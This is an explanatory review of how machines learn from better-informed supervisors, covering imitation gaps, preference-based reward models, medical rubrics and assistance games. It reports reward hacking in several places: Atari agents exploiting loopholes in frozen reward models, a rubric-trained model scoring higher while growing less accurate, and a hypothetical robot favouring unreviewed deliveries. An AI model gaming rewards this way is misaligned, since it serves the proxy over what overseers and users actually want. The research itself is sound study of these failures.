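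In another experiment, students that could see only a few squares of a grid learned to find a goal by copying teachers with various ranges of vision. Students became nearly optimal when their teachers saw exactly as far as they did, but performed much worse when the teachers could see even slightly further. The largest gaps in vision did not always produce the worst students.

Their remedy, ADVISOR, trains an extra policy purely by imitation, using only what the student can observe. The student imitates the expert where this policy confidently reproduces the expert's action, and learns from reward elsewhere. ADVISOR averaged 1 on Poisoned Doors, the best possible score. In a lava-crossing task with a light that the expert did not need, it averaged 0.8 while every other type of method got 0. On a standard task of navigating to a point in a realistic building, it succeeded 88% of the time,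 against 77% for imitation and 79% for reinforcement learning. When the goal was to find a type of object, it succeeded 30% of the time, slightly less than the 32% for reinforcement learning alone. ADVISOR also needs a reward signal, and people often turn to demonstrations because they don't have one.

### Inferring the goal while allowing for ignorance

A learner without a reward signal can still close the gap if it infers the goal and keeps track of what it doesn't know. The robot can infer from the demonstrations that the porter dislikes delay. If it also knows that the porter got the phone call and it did not, it can compare the expected delay of two minutes from guessing with half a minute from reading the notice. It then goes to read the notice, even though no demonstration contains that action.

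*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) analyses a puzzle with two doors. Opening the door with gold behind it gives a reward of 10, and opening the one with a tiger gives −100. The agent can listen for the tiger for a reward of −1, but the expert knows where the tiger is and so never listens. With perfect hearing and a discount factor of 0.9, a copy of the expert that picks a door at random averages −40.5, while an agent that listens first gets 8. The paper's method applies Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to the demonstrations, then plans for the best average result, given that the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door.

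The demonstrations cannot show how large the penalty for listening should be, because the expert never listens. Many inferred rewards would penalise listening simply because it is absent from the data. Vuorio and colleagues therefore have the designer supply a prior for the penalty on exploring, and they give the learner a simulator to practise in. The learner also has to know that the expert was better informed. If the robot assumed the porter knew no more than it did, it would conclude from the porter's behaviour that reading notices is worse than trying locked doors.

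Another way to close the gap is to keep consulting the expert. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, simulate a physician who takes into account a patient's mood and wealth, which privacy rules hide from the machine. Without those two facts, a machine with a complete model of how treatments work did no better than choosing treatments at random. When it was also given the physician's intended treatment, it outperformed every alternative, even though the physician alone did worse than random. A bad decision can still reveal what the person knows. Given two doors, a porter who always chose the locked one would be as informative as one who always chose the open one. Zhang and Bareinboim also prove that if the person's decisions depend only on things the machine can observe, the machine can ignore the advice without performing worse.

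### Language models that learn from better-informed teachers

Developers also use behaviour cloning to train large language models. After a model has learned to predict text in general, they fine-tune it on prompts paired with expert answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as teaching the model to imitate expert behaviour. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

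The expert who writes an answer may know things the model doesn't. Someone who knows a composer's date of birth writes it down and has no reason to add "I'm not sure". A model that lacks the fact can copy only the form of the answer, so it learns to respond to such questions with a plausible date. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) tested this by varying how many of the fine-tuning examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples slowly, and became more likely to make things up as it learned them.

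More recent work studies the problem in on-policy self-distillation, a technique that deliberately gives the teacher extra information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews its use in mathematical reasoning. A model attempts a mathematical problem. A second copy of the model, with the reference solution in its prompt, then gives its own next-token probabilities at every point of the attempt, and the first copy trains to match them. As in DAgger, the teacher labels states that the student has reached, so the technique deals with drift, but the teacher still has information that the student lacks.

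Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the best the student can do is average the teacher's probabilities over all the solutions the teacher might have seen. The remaining error, which training cannot remove, equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden solution, given what the student can see. For the porter's two doors, this error is exactly one bit.

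One experiment measured the teacher's advantage by cutting off the student's attempts partway and letting either the student or the teacher continue. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, when the original attempt had failed, the teacher reached the right answer in 77% of continuations and the student in 37%. For attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher therefore relies on its hidden information mostly where the student has gone wrong. About 70% of the training took place on attempts that never reached a correct answer. The proposed remedy is to train mostly on attempts whose final answers are correct.

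This remedy worked, but the imitation gap may not fully explain why. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested whether a teacher that had seen the solution chose better ways to continue an attempt than the student did. The table compares its results with the gains Hossain and colleagues measured on competition mathematics, all in percentage points.

| Model size (parameters) | Gain from standard self-distillation | Gain from training on verified attempts | Informed teacher's advantage in choosing continuations |
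|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 3.05 | 3.64 | 5.70 |
| 4 billion | 1.98 | 3.84 | 0.67 |
| 8 billion | 0.14 | 3.19 | −1.17 |

The standard method does worse in larger models, where the teacher's advantage is smaller. If the imitation gap were the main problem, it should do better there, so the result suggests that the larger models' teachers have less to teach. Training on verified attempts may help partly by teaching the model to finish, since 62% of all attempts at the smallest size reached the length limit without giving an answer.

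There is stronger evidence that a model trained to copy an expert loses the habit of checking. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model solve mathematics problems with and without the solution in view. The model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 180 times per answer without the solution and 9 times with it. Fine-tuning the model on 800 correct answers written without the solution lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 55% to 51%. Fine-tuning it instead on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view lowered the score from 55% to 20%, because the model learned to reason as if it already knew the result.

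The helped answers were also about six times shorter, so the model may have learned mainly to stop early. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) isolates the effect better. It reports fine-tuning four models, each on 800 of its own solutions generated without expressions of doubt. All four did worse on the AIME, with one falling from 50% to 30%. Some of the drops are small, since the AIME has only thirty questions and a fall from 13.3% to 6.7% is a difference of two questions. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports a related effect on the teacher's side. In a model that reasons at length before answering, showing the teacher more of the solution left fewer points where the reasoning could branch, but it made little difference in a model that answers more directly.

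Robert and Qader apply a test from robotics, under which a teacher can safely use hidden information only if the student can reconstruct it from what the student will see in use. In one driving system, a teacher that knew the exact positions of everything on the road successfully taught a student that had only a camera, because the positions were visible in the image. The answer to a mathematics problem fails this test, but a plan for solving it may pass. They cite a comparison in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. Students whose teacher saw only the final answer scored 59.5 on a general exam, below the 63.0 of students whose teacher saw nothing extra. Students whose teacher saw step-by-step hints with the working left out scored 71.3.

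## Asking the supervisor to judge rather than to demonstrate

People can often recognise good work that they could not produce. A ward sister who has never pushed a sample cart can still tell whether a delivery woke the patients. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged robot, but Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one to do backflips by comparing about 900 pairs of short clips in under an hour. A system that copies an expert perfectly is only as good as the expert, but one that learns from a judge can become better at the task than the judge is. The judge must still be able to tell good work from bad, which is harder when the work is too complex to check or only looks good.

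Judging also takes time. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person making comparisons supplies only a few hundred bits of information an hour.

### When most rewards are missing

Amodei and colleagues proposed the problem of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the learner sees its reward in only some episodes. Suppose a nurse reviews one in ten of the robot's deliveries. The robot can estimate the missing reviews from the sound meter, and it can also learn from the other nine trips how long each corridor takes and how often a trolley blocks the way.

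A delivery robot that learns from reviews must not count a missing review as zero. Every delivery takes time and so scores below zero, so the robot would learn to choose deliveries that nobody reviews. Estimating the missing rewards doesn't always help. Ibarz and colleagues tried semi-supervised training of their reward model and got no significant improvement.

### What a look at the reward is worth

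In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the learner chooses an action at each step and decides whether to observe the reward. It receives the reward either way, but each observation incurs a penalty c. The learner tries to maximise total reward minus total penalties.

Suppose the robot thinks that w, the penalty for disturbing the patients, is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. A short trip then scores −3.75 on average and a long one −3, so a robot that never asks will always go the long way. But if w is 0.5, the short way scores −2.5, which is half a point better. To find out, the robot has to take the short corridor once, at an average loss of 0.75, and pay for a review. There is an even chance that it then gains half a point on every later trip. Over n trips, asking on the first one pays off if

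0.25(n − 1) > 0.75 + c.

If a review takes five minutes, and a minute of the nurse's time counts as much as a minute of delay, the robot should ask only if it has more than 24 trips to make. It should also ask early, because the answer becomes less valuable as fewer trips remain. Krueger and colleagues point out that the best strategy in repeated choices like this is to ask for a while and then never again.

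Deciding whether to ask is harder if reviews are unreliable. Suppose a review points to the right value of w three times in four. The robot should switch to the short corridor only if it is more than 80% sure that w is 0.5, and a single review can make it only 75% sure. A robot that considers one question at a time will conclude that the answer could not change its route, and will never ask, even though two reviews that agree would make it 90% sure. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many questions in a row it would take to change the learner's decision. The learner asks only if the total penalty for those questions is below a set multiple of what it expects to lose by committing now. In their tests this rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it coped better with different penalties.

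Some rewards are not worth asking the supervisor about. Every delivery starts at the laboratory door, so knowing the reward for standing there cannot change a decision. In a maze shaped like a long Y, only the rewards beyond the fork matter. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the opposite case, where the paths divide at the start. Every reward along them then affects the choice, and the learner should ask about them all.

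Krueger and colleagues assume that someone is always available to answer. A monitored Markov decision process drops this assumption by adding a monitor, which determines what the learner sees and has its own states, actions and penalties. The monitor's state might include the expert's location. In one example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the learner can press a button to switch monitoring on, which lets it see its rewards but incurs a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the rewarding square with monitoring off, since the reward counts even when the learner doesn't see it. But the learner must first switch monitoring on to discover which square that is.

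The task stays the same when the supervisor is not watching. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a supervisor who leaves the room but would still give the same rewards if present. Some outcomes may stay permanently hidden, and the learner in that work assumes the worst about them, so it takes a visible pile of gold over a path that might lead to a greater treasure or to a snake. If the learner can never see any reward, caution does not help, because any policy might be the best one. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such cases "hopeless".

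### From comparisons to a reward model

Christiano and colleagues also saved the supervisor's time by training a reward model to predict the supervisor's judgements, then letting the learner practise using those predictions.

The supervisor watches two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call it a tie or decline to compare. The reward model is a neural network that assigns a reward r̂ to each moment of a clip, and R̂ is the clip's total. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores, gives the probability that the supervisor prefers clip 1 as

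P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R̂₁) / (exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂)).

Training adjusts the network to make the supervisor's choices as probable as possible. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximise r̂. The supervisor judges new clips from the improved policy, and the cycle repeats.

This is the same exponential rule that Bayesian IRL applies to an expert's actions. If the ward sister prefers a clip of a long trip to a clip of a short one in nine comparisons out of ten, the inferred w is 3.2, the same value as from the porter's own trips at β = 1. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding a point to both clips' rewards changes nothing. As Zeng and colleagues explain, the comparisons therefore leave the reward undetermined until somebody fixes its value for one reference option. The formula also implies that people never get an easy comparison wrong. Christiano and colleagues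 corrected for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons rather than scores because people gave them more consistently. On simulated robots, a model that predicted comparisons also worked much better than one that predicted scores, though on Atari games neither was consistently ahead. With 700 human comparisons per task, the learner nearly matched one trained on the true reward on simulated robot tasks. The Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 comparisons the learner made substantial progress on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert.

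Christiano and colleagues kept the cost down by having people judge less than 1% of the learner's behaviour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

Christiano and colleagues also tried to pick the most informative pairs of clips by training several reward models and asking the supervisor about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random, and Ibarz and colleagues later found no benefit from it. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the expected value of the information, the quantity in Krueger and colleagues' work, would be a better guide, but left it for later research.

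Learners could behave bizarrely when the comparisons stopped early. In Pong, one had picked up that losing points was bad but not that scoring was good, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons after

A supervisor can't reward good behaviour that never appears. In the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an untrained agent rarely does anything useful by chance, comparisons alone produced no progress. Ibarz and colleagues therefore first trained the agent to imitate an expert's play, then trained a reward model on up to 6,800 comparisons between pairs of 25-step clips. These clips covered at most 0.7% of the 50 million training steps.

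With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. It outplayed the human expert in Pong and Enduro, which even perfect imitation could not do. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Enduro, however, the expert played rather badly, and the demonstrations made performance worse.

In most of these experiments a program made the comparisons using the game's true score. Human contractors did about as well in most games but clearly worse in three. A supervisor can know what good play looks like and still give judgements that teach the wrong thing. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model then rewarded those movements for their own sake, and the player got stuck repeating them.

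Ibarz and colleagues also froze finished reward models and trained new players on them from scratch. In three games the players found loopholes, and their true scores fell steeply while their predicted rewards rose sharply. The problem did not persist when people kept comparing clips during training, because they could mark down each loophole as it appeared.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same order to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, selected partly for their ability to spot harmful answers. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, far more than the contractors could have made by reading the same number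 of answers in separate pairs. In the last stage, the model was trained on 31,000 prompts, with only the reward model scoring its answers.

To keep the model from exploiting errors in the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the first stage. For prompt x and answer y, the model maximised

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the policy after the first stage. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β points, so it has to earn at least that much more from the reward model to be worth the change.

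The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred those of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. But they agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. The reward model predicted the choices of the contractors it had learned from 72% of the time and those of other contractors 70% of the time, so it predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice did. The contractors had not written the customers' prompts, and they often had to guess what the customer wanted.

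### Criteria written by specialists

A contractor without medical training cannot judge which of two drug doses is right, and specialists' time is expensive. Developers have therefore begun to ask specialists to write rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A language model can then check any number of answers against the rubric.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a reward by dividing the weight of the criteria an answer meets by the total weight:

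r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and the avoidance of a known pitfall 0.9. Suppose a question about headaches has one criterion of each kind, and the pitfall is a wrong dose. A thorough answer with the wrong dose scores 2.0/2.9, or 0.69. An answer that covers only the essential point but avoids the wrong dose scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. The learner would get more reward for the dangerous answer.

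Gunjal and colleagues found such fixed weights brittle. They got better results overall when the grading model read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten. They used this version to compare several ways of training a small model, and tested each resulting model on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
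|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of ten, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a language model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' criteria were much more useful than expert answers, which supports asking the supervisor to judge. The size of the gap is less certain, because HealthBench grades with rubrics and the same language model graded answers in both training and the test. The last two rows suggest that a language model can write the criteria about as well as a physician if it has a good answer to work from. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports substantial gains from modest numbers of expert-written rubrics, both in following instructions and in longer tasks for AI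 agents.

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries wrote HealthBench's rubrics. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, physicians who wrote answers without AI help scored lower than its GPT-4.1 and o3 models (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*). Physicians as a group could therefore specify better answers than individual physicians wrote unaided, at least by the rubrics' standard.

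The physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of their verdicts and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians passed 77% of answers overall, and two people passing answers at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance, but not by a wide margin.

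Differences in strictness between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Differences between criteria account for 15.8%, and the rest depends on the particular case. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Supplying the missing context might therefore increase agreement more than choosing different physicians would.

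### Errors and gaps in expert rubrics

Even if every physician agreed on every criterion, the rubric could still leave out something important. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single medical error in each of a large set of answers without changing anything else. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet on HealthBench, the most common result was a tie between the original and the altered answer. Counting ties as half, the rubrics favoured the original 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On HealthBench Professional, which averages only about two criteria per question, they did hardly better than chance.

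Rubrics worked best for errors that their writers could foresee, such as telling a patient with chest pain to wait. Wrong doses were among the errors that affected the scores least, although the clinicians agreed that they mattered. To catch them with a rubric, a physician would have to list every wrong number that an answer might contain. When the rubric scores tied, Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim against search results. This caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also raised objections to 55% of the original answers, and nobody verified how many of those objections were right.

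These gaps matter more in training than in testing, because training rewards the model for exploiting them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on rubrics and had strong language models compare its answers with the original model's. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics were machine-generated, so the experiment does not show how much damage gaps in physicians' rubrics would do. A weak grading model also gave credit for criteria that the answers did not meet.

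Some criteria are also badly constructed. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, looked at criteria in HealthBench Professional that ask for "at least one of the following". An answer gets full marks for including one item on the list, so a learner has no reason to add a second. When they made each item a separate criterion worth an equal share of the points, scores on the affected conversations fell by as much as 15.9 percentage points. But the ranking of six models stayed the same, and the physicians may have intended to accept any one item. Dixit and Hosseini also had five language models look for other flaws. By majority vote, the models judged 56% of criteria too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, but they often disagreed about which ones, so the figure is only rough.

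Other criteria contradict each other. Clinicians who adapted HealthBench for Japan found an example in a question about cancer screening. Two criteria, worth seven points each, reward advice on other screenings and general lifestyle, while four others penalise straying from the question. Reviewers flagged 67 items, and *JHealthBench-L* (2026) traces the problems in about a third of them to the original criteria.

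A grader has to settle such conflicts, but *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) argues that better reasoning cannot supply a trade-off that the rubric omits. The specialist who writes a rubric therefore finds it harder to decide how much each thing matters than to know what matters, as does the programmer who tries to write a reward for driving.

One remedy is to test the rubric against the expert's verdicts before training on it. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), specialists grade a sample of work, and the developers turn their grading into a rubric. The developers use the rubric as a reward only if it ranks examples in the order the specialists preferred and tracks a separate human measure of quality on held-out examples. The specialists then grade fresh samples from time to time, because a rubric that fits the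 first sample may not fit later ones.

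## Treating supervision as a cooperative game

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert does the job without trying to teach the learner. A porter with a new apprentice rarely works like that. They might stop at the short corridor, point out the sleeping patients and only then take the long way, which makes the trip slower but leaves the apprentice less to guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in 2016 that people who teach machines have the same reason to put extra effort into demonstrating, and that the machine should interpret their actions as teaching. In their example, a robot that watches someone make coffee as efficiently as possible won't learn where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot has stood too long on the hotplate.

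They also point out that the robot should not adopt the person's reward as its own. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee rather than to want coffee for itself.

### The rules of the game

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, the dynamics, a discount factor γ, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ. At the start, chance draws the first state and θ from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step both players observe the state and act, and both receive the same reward. They therefore share one aim, which is to maximise the expected value of

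Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ).

In the porter's case, θ is w, the penalty for disturbing the patients. The robot's score depends on w, which it cannot observe, so the robot gains by learning its value and the porter gains by teaching it. Neither needs a separate reward to do so.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that working as if nobody were watching is not always the best way to teach. A person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each, where θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

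An expert who considers only their own output makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above. A robot that expects this will respond to two staples by making 90 more. If θ is 0.49, the person's two staples are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead made one of each, the robot would infer that the two items are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51. This lowers the value of the person's own work by 0.02 but raises the total by more than 4.

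By the same calculation, one of each is best for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). The person does better by departing from expert demonstration even when the robot expects it, so expert demonstration is not an equilibrium here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption that demonstrations are optimal.

They measured the effect in simulation. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for half of the available time. The robot inferred the reward from this demonstration by maximum-entropy IRL, then started from a random square and acted alone. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, while the teaching demonstrator also visited other good areas, accepting less reward to show more of the map. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost significantly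 less reward after teaching than after expert demonstration, and its estimate of the reward was closer to the truth. No real people took part, and the teacher knew exactly how the robot would learn.

Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately reliable person. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees. One that expects perfect behaviour predicts the same path for many different rewards, so the teacher can't show it which reward is right.

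### Reducing two players to one planner

Games in which several players hold private information are extremely hard to solve in general, because each player must reason about everything the others might have seen. But in an assistance game, the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with a single imaginary coordinator, who sees the state and both players' actions but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "make two staples if θ is below 0.45".

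The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole state. The number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ. The reduction also shows that the robot can discard the history of play and keep only its current beliefs about θ.

The problem is still difficult because the coordinator has to choose among so many rules. With three human actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules at every step. The reduction also assumes that somebody can program both players, but nobody can program the porter. Most practical methods therefore start with a fixed model of how the person behaves and search for the robot's best response to it.

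### A written reward as a clue

The same reasoning applies to a supervisor who writes the reward down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) bases its method on the idea that a written reward is reliable only in the situations its designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice had not considered when she wrote the reward.

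Let w* be the true weights on the features and w̃ the weights Alice wrote. The robot works out how it would behave under w̃ in the training environment, and φ̃ is the total of each feature it would collect there on average. It then assumes that

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

so Alice was more likely to write rewards that produce truly good behaviour in training. A larger β means a more reliable designer. In practice, the robot can treat its own behaviour under w̃ as if it were β expert demonstrations and run IRL on them.

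Suppose Alice's reward subtracts one point per step and gives lava a weight of 0. The training map has no lava, so weights of −10, 0 and 10 all lead to the same behaviour there, and the robot considers them equally plausible as the true weight even though Alice wrote 0. On a new map, the direct route crosses three squares of lava and the detour takes four extra steps. The average weight is 0, so a robot that plans for the average drives straight through the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because it would lose 4 points there but could lose 30 on the lava.

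The inference therefore shows the robot where its instructions are unreliable, but the caution comes from planning for the worst case. Worst-case planning is an extra assumption, since an assistance-game robot that can learn nothing more does best by maximising its average estimate of the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They suggest asking the designer further questions instead.

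In simulations, robots using this method reliably avoided lava when they had a sensor for each type of terrain. When they had only 50 raw measurements of the terrain and no lava detector, they still did better than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds of robot did worse when they first sorted each square into one of the terrains Alice knew about. The literal robot sometimes mistook lava for the target. For robots using the method, inference became harder because it relied on routes planned on the sorted map, and those routes are not linearly related to the raw measurements.

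### Building houses with a machine

For years researchers could only solve assistance games with about twenty possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a building game based on Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house, but both the person and the assistant can place and break blocks. Each correct change earns the pair a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

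A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action by using a neural network to estimate which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses these predictions to plan.

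The assistant also needs a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of which included a human helper. Simulated people who only maximised reward were poor substitutes for real ones, because they completed about 96% of a house in five minutes while real people completed 42%. The best model of a person combined imitation of the recordings with some planning, and completed 44%.

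The table compares the resulting assistant with one trained first to predict builders' actions and then to imitate the human helper. The first two columns of results come from simulated partners, and the ratings come from a study with 16 people.

| Assistant | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
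| Imitates a human helper | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one block of a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the others. The imitator had only nine sessions with a helper to learn from, so more data might narrow the gap. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human judgements, because a single move, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge.

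AssistanceZero requires less of people than the original theory does. Its simulated partner knows the goal but does not choose its actions to teach the assistant, which still learns from them.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to language models that receive ambiguous requests. The assistant lists what the user might mean and simulates the user's answer to a possible question. It asks only if the expected improvement in its work outweighs the user's effort to read and reply. On household tasks it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often found no advantage in asking first. A language model played the users, so the results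 depend on how closely it resembles real users.

### Learning a shared code over many rounds

A person and a robot who have just met have no agreed way to interpret each other's actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms that provably let both partners learn one. In each round, the person acts on a new preference. The robot sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the score.

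They compare the pair's total score with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Searching all such pairs is impractical, since ten possible preferences and three actions per player already give about 1.6 million. Their algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. If the partners agree in advance on how to translate sequences of the person's actions into policies for the robot, the shortfall grows only as about T^(1/2). Halving the average shortfall per round then takes about 4 times as many rounds, rather than 16 times. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists doubt.

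The robot can use any of a broad class of learning algorithms that adapt quickly. The person has the harder task of computing good policies for both partners and changing their own policy rarely enough for the robot to keep up. No porter will do that, so the theorem describes what two well-designed partners could achieve.

### When people are not teaching

A robot that expects to be taught can misread someone who is simply doing a task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that needs to know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't trying to teach uses the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A robot that expects no teaching (a literal robot) becomes two-thirds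 sure that grass is forbidden. A robot that expects teaching becomes certain, and is wrong if the person just happened to choose the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is at least as costly as the opposite one in any game with a shared reward. Let H₀ be a person who just does the task and R₀ the robot's best response to them. Let H₁ be a person who teaches R₀, and R₁ the best response to H₁. The payoffs U then satisfy

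U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to its own kind of person. The middle step holds because teaching R₀ does at least as well as ignoring it. So a literal robot paired with a teacher never does worse than a robot that expects teaching but is paired with someone who isn't teaching.

They also used data from 60 people who crossed grids of safe and dangerous tiles. In half of the conditions, participants were asked to teach, and knew that another person would learn from their path and that they would share in the learner's winnings. Even with these participants, the literal robot identified the reward slightly more often than the robot that expects teaching, though the difference was not significant. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of them. When that mixture was simulated,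 the accuracy of the robot that expects teaching fell to 90%, which explains only part of its poor performance.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can leave the person with no way to correct it. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and each partner will add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot starts out 80% sure that they want the tall one. If the person places a block at the side, the literal robot becomes only one-third sure of the wide shape, because people who want the tall one also start at the side half the time. It therefore puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, so the result is the tall shape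 either way.

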